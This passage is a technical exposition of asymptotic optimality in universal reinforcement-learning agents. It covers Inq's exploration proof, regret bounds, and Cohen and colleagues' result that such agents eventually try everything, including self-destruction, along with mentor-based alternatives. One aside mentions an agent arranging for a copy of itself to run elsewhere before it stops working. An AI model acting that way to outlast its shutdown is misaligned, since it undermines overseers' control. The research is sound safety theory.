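Inq's designers admit that this may look inefficient, but the value of an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would "plummet infinitely often". The earlier policy that always finished its runs of three downs had this problem, and its gap of 0.095 recurred in every run. Inq can go back to up after the first down. If its total probability of exploring stays below 1%, its gap stays below 0.005, even during an expedition.

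The limit of 1 in 47,000 applies to drawing one particular expedition three times, and Inq may take the same three actions in other ways. Suppose that three downs in a row might unlock a better reward. After the first down, two more are enough, so the best new two-step expedition is to play down twice. After the second down, the best one-step expedition is to play down once. If Inq expects to learn enough for the caps to apply, the chance of getting through the run in this way is

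$$\frac1{36}\cdot\frac1{12}\cdot\frac12 = \frac1{864}$$

Keeping older expeditions available guarantees Inq a chance of finishing any particular plan. Without that guarantee, the proof could not use the plan to limit the errors in Inq's beliefs. An old expedition's probability also stays fixed, because the formula uses the gain expected at the start. An expedition that begins with probability $p$ therefore has probability $p^m$ of running to the end.

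### Finite information makes exploration fade

The proof starts from the limit on how much there is to learn. Write $p_t(m)$ for the probability of beginning an $m$-step expedition at step $t$. Inq completes the expedition with probability $p_t(m)^m$, and in that case it expects to gain at least $p_t(m)/\eta$ bits, since $p_t(m)$ is never more than $\eta$ times the expected gain. Information gain is never negative, so Inq's overall expected gain from the next $m$ steps is at least

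$$\frac{p_t(m)^{m+1}}{\eta}$$

Now take starting points that are $m$ steps apart, so that the expeditions do not overlap. The gains from all of them cannot add up to more than the entropy of the prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, on average over the agent's hypotheses. As with BayesExp, dividing by $w(\mu)$ turns this into a limit for the true environment. There are $m$ such sets of starting points, and together they cover every step:

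$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t} p_t(m)^{m+1}\right] \;\le\; \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

The expected sum is finite, so with probability 1 the sum itself is finite. Its terms must then go to zero, and so must $p_t(m)$.

For an agent with two equally likely environments, $\eta = 1$ and $m = 1$, the right side is 2. Each step at which the agent's probability of taking a one-step expedition exceeds 10% adds more than $0.1^2$ to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 200.

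Inq considers infinitely many expeditions, so their probabilities could add up to a large total even if each one shrinks. The caps prevent this by limiting the combined probability of all expeditions of 100 steps or more to at most 1%. Shorter expeditions have only 4,950 combinations of length and starting point, and since the probability of each goes to zero, their sum eventually stays below 1%. The total then stays below 2%. The same reasoning works for any threshold, so Inq's total probability of exploring goes to zero.

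### Ignorance keeps exploration alive

Exploration must not fade while the agent is still wrong about something that matters. Suppose the mixture's probability for some outcome of a three-step plan is off by at least 0.1 infinitely often. The prediction error, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is then at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$ each time. By the inequality used for information-seeking agents, the plan's expected information gain is at least this error multiplied by the posterior probability of the true environment, $w(\mu \mid h)$. If that probability never drops below 1/2, the expected gain is at least 0.005 each time.

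The three-step expedition is the most informative three-step plan, so its expected information gain is at least as large. With $\eta = 1$, Inq would therefore begin it with a probability of at least 0.005 at infinitely many steps. Each of these steps would add at least $0.005^4$ to the sum above, so the sum would be infinite, which has probability zero.

The same argument works for any size of error, any fixed length of plan and any positive lower bound on $w(\mu \mid h)$, and with probability 1 such a bound exists. Inq's forecasts therefore become accurate for every plan of fixed length, including plans that it never carries out in full.

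BayesExp reaches accurate forecasts by lowering its threshold for exploring over time. Inq needs no such schedule, because lasting errors in its forecasts would keep its probability of exploring from falling.

### From accurate forecasts to a closing gap

An agent with accurate forecasts can choose well, provided that it can ignore the distant future. Pick a small $\varepsilon$ and a number of steps $m$ beyond which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight remains. Wait until the mixture $\xi$ estimates the rewards from the next $m$ steps to within $\varepsilon$, both for the truly optimal policy $\pi^*_\mu$ and for the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$. Then

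$$V^{*}_{\mu} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\xi} + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\xi} + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\mu} + 4\varepsilon$$

The proof follows the one for Thompson sampling, with the mixture replacing the drawn hypothesis. Each switch between the true environment and the mixture changes the value by at most $\varepsilon$ from errors within $m$ steps and at most $\varepsilon$ from everything later.

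Inq does not follow $\pi^*_\xi$ exactly, since it may explore at any step. But its probability of exploring during the next $m$ steps goes to zero, because $m$ is fixed and the probability for each step goes to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $m$ is 44. If the probability of exploring is at most 0.0001 per step, Inq has less than a 0.5% chance of exploring during those 44 steps, and its value gap is below 0.045. The same argument works with any smaller $\varepsilon$ and gives a smaller bound, so the gap converges to zero.

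### What the theorem assumes

Inq's list of hypotheses must include the true environment. Suppose Inq considers only two hypotheses about arm B, that it never improves or that it improves before step 100. If Inq tests B at step 100 and finds no improvement, it becomes certain that B never improves. It then expects no information from any expedition, so its probability of exploring is exactly zero. If B improves at step 1,000, Inq will never find out. Putting all computable environments on the list makes this kind of mistake much less likely.

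The prior must also have finite entropy. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* states that the results hold whenever the list contains the true environment and the prior gives every environment on it a positive probability. However, the proof also uses the limit on total information, which gives no bound when the prior has infinite entropy, as the usual universal prior does.

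### No guarantee of speed

The theorem gives no rate at which the gap closes. The bound on the sum limits how many steps can have a high probability of exploration, but not when they occur. It is also very loose for long expeditions. With the same two equally likely environments and $\eta = 1$, it allows up to 600 million steps at which the probability of beginning a three-step expedition exceeds 1%. For ten-step expeditions, it allows about $10^{38}$ steps at which the probability exceeds half its cap.

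Exploration can also fade slowly because the probabilities of many possible expeditions add up. Suppose that $\eta = 1$ and every expedition has an expected gain of only 0.001 bits. The 45 combinations of length and starting point for expeditions of up to nine steps add 4.5 percentage points to the probability of exploring. Longer expeditions reach their probability caps and add another 10 points. Inq therefore explores 14.5% of the time, although it expects to learn almost nothing. If the expected gain falls to a millionth of a bit, it still explores 1.5% of the time. In general, once the gain is small, dividing it by 1,000 divides the probability of exploring by only about 10.

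A smaller $\eta$ reduces this loss, and the theorem holds for any positive $\eta$. But a smaller $\eta$ also means the agent takes longer to investigate a question that matters. Inq's designers hoped to prove limits on its losses later, at least for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to every state.

AIQI, the agent that takes random actions at a constant rate $\tau$, has a weaker guarantee and is no faster in the worst case. To ensure a final gap of at most $\varepsilon$ under geometric discounting, Kim and Lee require $\tau$ to be no more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the limit is 0.0005. With two actions to choose from, the chance that the agent acts randomly three times in a row and follows a particular plan each time is about one in 64 billion. Kim and Lee proved a similar guarantee for Self-AIXI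 with added random actions, without some strong assumptions in Self-AIXI's original proof. They suggest replacing AIQI's random actions with a search for knowledge, as in Inq, but have not yet analysed the resulting agent.

### When the horizon keeps growing

The last step of Inq's proof relies on a fixed $m$. Inq's forecasts eventually become accurate for plans of any given length, but this may take longer for longer plans. If the effective horizon grows with the agent's age, the agent may always need to look further ahead than it can forecast accurately. Suppose the error at age $t$ for plans of $k$ steps is $k/(k+t)$. This goes to zero for any fixed $k$, but if the agent always plans $k = t$ steps ahead, the error is always 1/2.

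Inq's designers suspected that it would not be strongly optimal with such a horizon. The second pair of up/down environments, with discount weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, shows that they were right for at least one list of hypotheses. An agent that starts a run of downs at step $t$ must continue for $t$ steps to unlock the better reward. Suppose Inq is 99% sure nothing will ever improve, but a run begun at step 1,000 or later would in fact unlock the reward. A full run is worthwhile only if success is more likely than not, so the Bayes-optimal policy never starts one.

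Inq would therefore have to complete most of the run by exploring. During the first 500 steps of a run that begins at step 1,000, Inq can learn only from expeditions of at least 500 steps. The caps limit the combined probability of these expeditions to 1/500 per step, and Inq would have to choose them about 500 times in a row. Later runs are longer, and Inq is even less likely to complete them. It will almost certainly never unlock the reward, so its gap will stay at least 1/8 forever.

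Another agent might succeed where Inq fails. Inq's designers "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof. Catt (2022) still treats the question as open in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

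## How much reward does exploration cost?

The value gap leaves out whatever an agent has already paid for its exploration, whereas regret counts the entire loss from the first step. For the first $m$ steps, it is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

The first term is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve in $m$ steps, including policies designed with full knowledge of $\mu$. Regret is undiscounted, so a reward lost at step 1,000,000 counts as much as one lost at step 1.

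Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in it, meaning that average regret per step, $R_m/m$, goes to zero. The class of all computable environments is not learnable. In the earlier pair of environments, a wrong first action leads to reward 0 forever, so regret grows by one per step whatever the agent does later.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They find three approaches to it in the literature: assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it enough knowledge to avoid disaster, and letting it ask for help. They put asymptotic optimality in the first group, because it measures an agent in hell only against what is still possible there.

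### When an agent can make up for its mistakes

An environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\right| \to 0$$

The first expectation is the best value available at step $t$ to an agent that has acted optimally all along. The second is the best value available to an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ until then. In a recoverable environment, the difference goes to zero as $t$ grows, even for the worst possible $\pi$.

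Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning its average regret goes to zero, if the environment is recoverable and the discount function meets three conditions. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable list of environments, so under these discount conditions it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment on its list.

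The proof compares the agent with a rival policy. Let $d_k$ be the rival's expected reward at step $k$ minus the agent's. Late in life, the rival's past gives it almost no advantage, because the environment is recoverable. The agent also obtains nearly all the value available from its own history, because it is optimal in mean. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is therefore a step $t_0$ such that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k d_k < \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

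This limits discounted sums, whereas regret is a plain sum. To get from one to the other, the proof adds up the inequalities for different $t$, with weights that make every step count exactly once. The method comes from Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, and dividing the result by $m$ gives a limit on the average regret:

$$\frac{R_m(\pi,\mu)}{m} \;\le\; \frac{t_0}{m} + \varepsilon + \frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}\cdot\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

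The first term allows for losing all reward before $t_0$, the second for losing $\varepsilon$ per step afterwards, and the third for the last horizon, which extends beyond step $m$. With a discount factor of 0.9, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 10{,}000$, the agent loses at most about 20,000 units of reward in its first million steps, or 2%. Over 100 million steps, the limit is about 1%. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would lower the limit further, but the theorem gives no way to calculate how late $t_0$ would then be.

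### Three conditions on the discount function

The theorem requires that every step has a positive weight, that the weights never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. A bandit with one arm that always gives 1 and another that always gives 0 shows what can go wrong without these conditions. It is recoverable because the good arm is always available.

Suppose that even-numbered steps have zero weight. A policy that pulls the bad arm at every even step then has no value gap, but it loses half the available reward.

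Weights that go up and down can cause the same loss even if they are all positive. Let the weight of step $k$ be $0.9^k$ when $k$ is odd and $0.9^k/k$ when $k$ is even. The same policy now has a value gap of at most about $1.1/t$, which goes to zero, but its average regret is still 1/2.

The third condition seems stricter than it has to be for regret. Leike and colleagues warn that if the horizon grows in proportion to age, a policy may repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring. The earlier policy that plays in random stretches between powers of two does this, and will repeatedly have spent half its life on the bad arm. But regret is an expectation, and these stretches become less and less likely, so the policy's average regret goes to zero. After a million steps it is about 6%. Hutter had shown that if the horizon grows in proportion to age or more slowly, and the discounted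 value converges, then the average reward converges to the same limit.

The theorem fails if the horizon grows much faster than age, as it does with Hutter's weights $1/(k\ln^2 k)$. Suppose a policy pulls the bad arm from step $T$ to step $2T$ whenever $T$ is 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each number being the square of the one before. The stretch that begins at step 65,536 has about 6% of the remaining weight, and the next, which begins at about step 4.3 billion, has 3%. The value gap goes to zero, but at the end of every stretch the agent has pulled the bad arm on at least half of its steps, so its average regret keeps returning to 1/2 or more.

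### Why geometric discounting makes recovery harder

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but few environments are recoverable under it. Suppose that a mistake sends the agent into a corridor, and it must take 10 steps without reward to return to a place that gives 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best value from the start of the corridor is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, compared with 1 for an agent that made no mistake. The difference is 0.65 whatever the agent's age, so the environment isn't recoverable, even though the agent loses only 10 units of reward. Leike and colleagues (2017) note that with a constant horizon, recovery must become faster as time passes.

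Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. Suppose it can either collect 0.5 per step where it is or walk 10 steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step. Under this discounting, walking has a value of 0.35 and staying has a value of 0.5, so the optimal policy is to stay. An agent that stays has a value gap of zero at every step, but after a million steps it has collected about 500,000 less reward than it could have.

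Leike and colleagues suggest the weights $\gamma_k = e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, already familiar for their slowly growing horizon. The total weight from step $t$ onwards is roughly $2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, and the effective horizon is therefore

$$H_t(\varepsilon) \approx 2\sqrt{t}\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon + \left(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)^2$$

The printed formula lacks the factor 2. This horizon grows without limit but shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age. Ten steps in the corridor account for 39% of the remaining weight at step 100, 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million. The environment is now recoverable. In the second example, an agent that knows its environment sets out for the better place at about step 60 and loses only about 30 units in total.

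With any horizon that grows without limit, every finite-state process is recoverable if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. This holds even if the agent can't observe the state directly. Thompson sampling can use such a horizon because its optimality in mean doesn't depend on the discount function. Inq's proof of strong optimality requires a bounded horizon, under which far fewer environments are recoverable.

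### Low regret with a gap that keeps returning

The converse of the theorem is false. In the bandit with arms that give 0 and 1, let a policy pull the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. It loses 20 units of reward in the first million steps and 30 in the first billion, so its regret grows only logarithmically. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the value gap is at least 0.1 whenever it pulls the bad arm. The policy is therefore weakly optimal in this bandit but not optimal in mean, like the earlier policy that tests an arm on a fixed schedule.

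### One unit or fifty

Even if two agents learn to act well, one may lose much more reward along the way. In the earlier bandit with 101 arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe arm, which gives a reward of 0.99, and never looks for the one arm among the other 100 that gives a reward of 1. It loses 0.01 per step, or 1 unit over 100 steps.

A Thompson sampler never chooses the safe arm, because under every hypothesis some other arm gives a reward of 1. It tries the other arms one after another and makes 49.5 useless pulls on average before it finds the right one, so it loses about 50 units of reward. Before its first step, its expected discounted value is about 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

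The figure of 50 applies to an agent that drops an arm after a single bad pull. Leike and colleagues' algorithm keeps each hypothesis for a whole effective horizon, even if the first reward contradicts it. With phases of 22 steps, their algorithm can try at most five arms in 100 steps, and it loses about 97 of the 100 units.

Over a longer life the Thompson sampler overtakes the Bayes-optimal agent, because it loses nothing once it has found the best arm, while the Bayes-optimal agent goes on losing 0.01 per step. If the sampler drops each bad arm immediately, it is ahead after about 5,000 steps. By step one million the Bayes-optimal agent has lost 10,000 units. This loss comes from its discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9999, trying the arms would have an expected value of about 0.995, so the Bayes-optimal agent would try them too.

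Thompson sampling can also get arbitrarily close to Bayes-optimal value. AIXI's hypothesis class is broad enough to contain the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ itself. Suppose the designer gives $\xi$ a prior probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% among all hypotheses in their original proportions. The new mixture is the same as the old one, since $0.99\,\xi + 0.01\,\xi = \xi$. The predictions of $\xi$ therefore always match those of the whole mixture, so Bayes' rule never changes the probability of $\xi$.

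The agent then draws $\xi$ in 99% of its phases, and the optimal policy for $\xi$ is the Bayes-optimal policy. If each phase covers at least 90% of the remaining discount weight, the agent's expected value under the mixture is within about 0.011 of the maximum. Raising the 99% brings this value closer to the maximum. The agent remains optimal in mean, because every environment keeps some probability, but it explores less often. In the bandit with 101 arms, it needs about 5,000 phases on average to find the best arm, instead of about 50.

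### Different questions, different costs

Thompson sampling tests only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis, whereas an information-seeking phase can test anything, including parts of the environment the agent already knows to be unrewarding. Leike and colleagues consider such exploration too demanding for an agent meant to collect reward.

Which approach loses more reward depends on where the useful information is. Two variants of the 101-armed bandit show this. In the first, the agent can use one step, without reward, to read a panel that identifies the best arm. In the second, the agent already knows which arm gives a reward of 1, but it also has 1,000 switches. Flipping a switch takes one step without reward and reveals one bit about something that never affects reward. The table gives the expected loss over a million steps with a discount factor of 0.9. It assumes that all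 three agents can change course after every step, and that the information-seeking agent collects reward only once it has nothing left to learn.

| Environment | Bayes-optimal | Thompson sampling | Information-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 arms | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 101 arms and a panel | 10,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Known best arm and 1,000 switches | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The Bayes-optimal agent doesn't read the panel because waiting one step for a reward of 1 has a value of 0.9, less than the 0.99 it can get now. The Thompson sampler doesn't read it either, as in the earlier panel example. For the information-seeking agent, reading the panel is the best experiment available, yielding 6.6 bits, but the agent would just as readily flip all the switches.

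A possible compromise is to seek only information about which policy is best. Leike and colleagues point to information-directed sampling, a bandit method that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy published in 2014, which weighs expected reward against this kind of information. An agent using it would ignore the switches. But reward and bits are different units, and Leike and colleagues object that the exchange rate between them is artificial.

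### Known rates for Markov decision processes

Sublinear regret can still be enormous, so theorists also want to know how fast it grows. For finite Markov decision processes they have precise answers. Peter Auer, Thomas Jaksch and Ronald Ortner proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than

$$\sqrt{D\,S\,A\,T}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the fastest route. For 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 20, and ignoring constant factors, this is 20,000 units over a million steps, or 2% of the maximum possible reward. Over 100 million steps it is 0.2%.

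*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) presents the first efficient algorithm that matches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. That rate replaces the diameter with the span, the largest difference the starting state can make to long-run total reward. The span is never larger than the diameter. However, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that the guarantee reaches this rate only after a very long time. If the span in the example is also 20, their formula for this delay gives about $10^{59}$ steps. Their own algorithm reduces it to about 800,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If given the span in advance, their algorithm also has almost constant regret in deterministic processes.

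These results still assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Zamir and colleagues also study $\gamma$-regret, which doesn't need this assumption because it compares the agent's rewards with the best value available from the states the agent reaches. Like the value gap, it doesn't count the loss from entering a trap.

An agent that can ask for help may achieve sublinear regret even if some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues let their agent query a mentor, who shows which action they would take in the current state. The agent also assumes that what it learns in one state applies to similar states. Its regret relative to the mentor and its number of queries both grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, even with infinitely many states. The rate depends heavily on the dimension $n$ of the state space, since the exponent of $T$ in the regret bound is $\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}$.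 Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% of the maximum reward in one dimension and more than 50% in ten.

### Why no such rate covers every environment

For universal agents, the 2016 theorem provides no rate, and Leike and colleagues think finite guarantees are probably impossible without further assumptions. Recoverability alone isn't enough. Suppose an environment gives no reward until the agent enters a certain sequence of $k$ binary actions, after which it gives 1 forever. The agent can retry without limit, so the environment is recoverable when the horizon grows. A policy that knows the sequence needs only $k$ steps.

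In a million steps, an agent can try at most a million different sequences. If $k$ is 30, there are more than a billion sequences, so for at least one of them the agent has less than a 0.1% chance of success, and its regret is at least 99.9% of the maximum. If the agent lives longer, a larger $k$ has the same effect. The class of computable environments contains these environments for every $k$, so no single rate can hold for the whole class.

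A finite list of environments allows finite guarantees. For example, there is a limit on the number of bad steps taken by MERL, an agent that tests the policy its hypotheses disagree about most. The limit is on the number of steps with a large value gap, not on lost reward. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some unrealistic classes of environments, an agent minimises this number by going straight into a trap, where it receives little reward forever but never makes another mistake. They regard this as a failure of the criterion. MERL does not head straight for the trap, so its guarantees for such classes look worse than those of an agent that does.

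## Does thorough exploration lead the agent into traps?

Traps are a more general problem for asymptotic optimality than for the criterion of minimising bad steps. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the true environment, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses access to it.

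Suppose an agent collects 0.5 per step and can also press a red button. Each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent and otherwise changes nothing. Once the agent is destroyed, every reward is 0. An agent that knew this would never press the button. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent keeps pressing it, because in some other computable environment the next press would bring a reward of 1 on every step from then on. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

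### Access and heaven

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if four things exist:

- a computable plan;
- a type of situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring;
- a fixed number of steps $k$;
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$.

Whenever the situation arises, following the plan for $k$ steps must cause the event with probability above $\varepsilon$. In the example, the plan is to press the button, the situation is any step when the agent is still intact, $k$ is 1, and $\varepsilon$ can be anything below 1%. An event that fails this test "becomes inaccessible".

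The "or" in the theorem is necessary because some events exclude each other. If an agent faces two rooms whose doors lock permanently behind it, entering one makes entering the other inaccessible.

The theorem also requires the No Heaven assumption, under which the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. Single rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value never exceeds 0.53. The assumption excludes environments where the agent can keep receiving near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent could stop exploring without risking its optimality, since no environment could offer it anything better.

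A designer might try to use this exception by promising the agent maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues reply that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy, and that the existing agents (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) try everything even when such reward is available.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof uses the same kind of environment as Orseau's theorem, but it starts from the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal and concludes that the agent cannot stop exploring.

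Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and suppose that with positive probability the agent presses the button exactly $n-1$ times, although it could still press it again. Let $\nu^n$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until the $n$th press and then gives reward 1 forever. A program for $\nu^n$ only has to run the program for $\mu$ and count presses, so $\nu^n$ is computable, and the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too.

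An agent that never makes the $n$th press has the same history in both environments. In $\nu^n$, however, one more press would be worth 1, while the agent's own policy is worth about as much as in $\mu$. By the No Heaven assumption, that is at most $1-\delta$ for some $\delta > 0$. In the long run, therefore,

$$V^*_{\nu^n}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu^n}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \frac{\delta}{2}$$

at every step. The gap never closes, which contradicts strong optimality. Randomising doesn't help, because if the agent never presses again, its probability of ever doing so must shrink to zero along that history. The prospect of a future press then adds almost nothing to its value.

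Suppose the agent completes a three-action plan only finitely often. By the argument for shorter plans, it still carries out the first two actions infinitely often. All but finitely many of those times, it stops one action short of heaven in some computable environment, so the same gap recurs. By induction, the agent must complete every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often, from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma.

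The theorem follows quickly. If an event stays accessible, the agent infinitely often carries out the plan that can cause it. The chance that the event has not happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows.

Weakly optimal agents have slightly more freedom, because weak optimality only requires the average gap to vanish. They can ignore opportunities that take up a vanishing share of their time, so the theorem for weak optimality covers only situations that recur at a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. A weakly optimal agent could leave the red button alone forever if it worked only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, but would have to keep pressing it if it worked at every tenth step.

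Neither theorem is about optimality in mean, the property that Thompson sampling is known to have. But a Thompson sampler presses the button too, because it eventually draws $\nu^n$ or a similar hypothesis. It keeps making the useless detour in the earlier example for the same reason.

### How soon, and what counts as destruction?

The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed. In the example, an agent can be strongly optimal if it presses the button with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It then has an 87% chance of surviving its first million steps, and its chance of survival stays above 50% until about step $10^{30}$. AIQI, which takes random actions at a constant rate, would be destroyed much sooner. With the settings calculated earlier for a final gap of 0.05, it presses the button at random about once every 4,000 steps, so it survives for 400,000 steps on average.

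How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how fast an agent explores and how common the dangers are. An agent with a limited working life might finish its job intact. But a designer who wants it to learn something useful in that time has to make it explore faster, which also exposes it to danger sooner.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later observations no longer depend on the agent's actions. Either definition might fail in odd cases, such as when an agent arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops working. Their theorem holds for any event, so it doesn't depend on how "destroyed" is defined. For sceptics, they formally define it as the set of histories about which a particular human, modelled as a probability distribution over answers, would say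 with more than 90% probability that the agent seemed to have been destroyed.

The term "incapacitated" is harder to justify. It describes an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction. The paper argues that this would be a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. It concedes that the term does not suit a chess program, which never had such means.

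The formal condition is weaker than this suggests. Suppose the first press of the button has a 1/2 chance of destroying the agent, the second a 1/4 chance, the third 1/8, and so on. An agent that presses forever survives with probability about 29%. Destruction then becomes inaccessible under the definition, because the risk eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$, but the agent has lost none of its abilities. The same is true if someone makes the button safe by fitting a cover. The theorem rules out only the case where the danger persists at a fixed level and the agent remains intact forever. That case still includes many ordinary hazards, such as cliffs and moving vehicles.

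### What the usual assumption hides

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Trying everything is then sensible, and algorithms that do so have strong guarantees. If the assumption is false, the same algorithms lead the agent into traps. Cohen and colleagues note that algorithms that assume noise follows a bell curve often do only slightly worse when it has another shape, whereas an algorithm that ignores permanent damage may fail completely.

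*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes a similar point about methods that divide learning into episodes and measure regret in each episode from the state where the last one ended. Entering a trap then adds no regret in later episodes, because the agent is compared only with what it could achieve from inside the trap. Algorithms with low regret by this standard across a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

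One objection is that the agent in the theorem has to take too many possibilities seriously. In the LessWrong discussion *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a commenter argued that we can act well without exploring so exhaustively, because we know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. Michael Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" of this, and that even under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must either give up knowledge or risk destruction.

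Both are partly right. The proof requires $\nu^n$ to be on the agent's list. If the button is only harmful under every hypothesis on the list, an agent can be asymptotically optimal over that list without ever touching the button. But someone then has to know in advance which hypotheses to leave out, and a universal agent, by definition, includes every computable one.

### Can Bayes-optimality solve the problem?

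The simplest response is to give up asymptotic optimality and let a Bayes-optimal agent stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. Dai asked in the same discussion why the paper did not recommend this. Cohen agreed that the Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety less badly, but would not say that it does so correctly. How much such an agent explores depends on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior.

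If an agent thinks that pressing the red button has a 45% chance of bringing reward 1 forever and a 55% chance of destroying the agent, pressing is worth 0.45 and the agent keeps its 0.5. An agent with the two probabilities reversed values pressing at 0.55, so it presses. Bayes-optimality doesn't make this second agent safe, and it may learn nothing before pressing that corrects its estimate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* likewise notes that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

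Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that exploration without any violations requires a mentor who already avoids them, but he saw room for a different kind of safe exploration. Once an agent has a good model of the world, it can look for things it is uncertain about and can test with almost no risk of permanent consequences. For example, someone trying a new food doesn't know whether they will like it, but is confident that it will not kill them.

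This restricts exploration to questions the agent already knows to be safe. The rule is sensible for an agent with an accurate model, but it doesn't provide a safe way to acquire that model. An agent that follows it also gives up asymptotic optimality, since the best option may require an action that the agent can't certify as safe.

Theorists still pursue the older goal. Kim and Lee present their version of it as a central result for AIQI, and Meulemans and colleagues favour adding exploration to AIXI. These aims are reasonable if mistakes are reversible. If they aren't, the Try Everything Lemma gives us reason to be cautious about any agent that has the guarantee.

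### Mentee: letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, and they compare this to raising children. Parents can accept a broken arm but not a broken neck, so they try to keep the child's surroundings nearly free of permanent harm until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but at some steps it lets the mentor choose instead. The mentor might be a human or an existing system that people trust, and need not be near optimal. Where the mentor can recognise danger, Cohen and colleagues prefer a simpler arrangement in which the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. But a complicated sequence of actions may be dangerous without looking dangerous. A mentor who could not recognise the danger might still never carry out the sequence, because it is complicated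 and unfamiliar.

Mentee decides when to defer with a formula like Inq's. The probability of deferring is

$$p(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m\ge 1} c_m\left(\sum_{k<m}\min\{\eta\,G_{m,k}/m,\;1\}\right)$$

where the weight $c_m$ equals the cap on each of Inq's $m$-step expeditions, and $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. Inq calculates the gain from the most informative plan available. Mentee calculates it from its best prediction of what the mentor would do, and it counts information about the mentor's policy as well as about the environment.

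Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and Mentee expects to gain one bit no matter how long the mentor acts. Mentee then defers to the mentor with a probability of about 6%. If the expected gain falls to a thousandth of a bit, the probability also falls by a factor of a thousand. Inq's exploration fades much more slowly as the gain shrinks.

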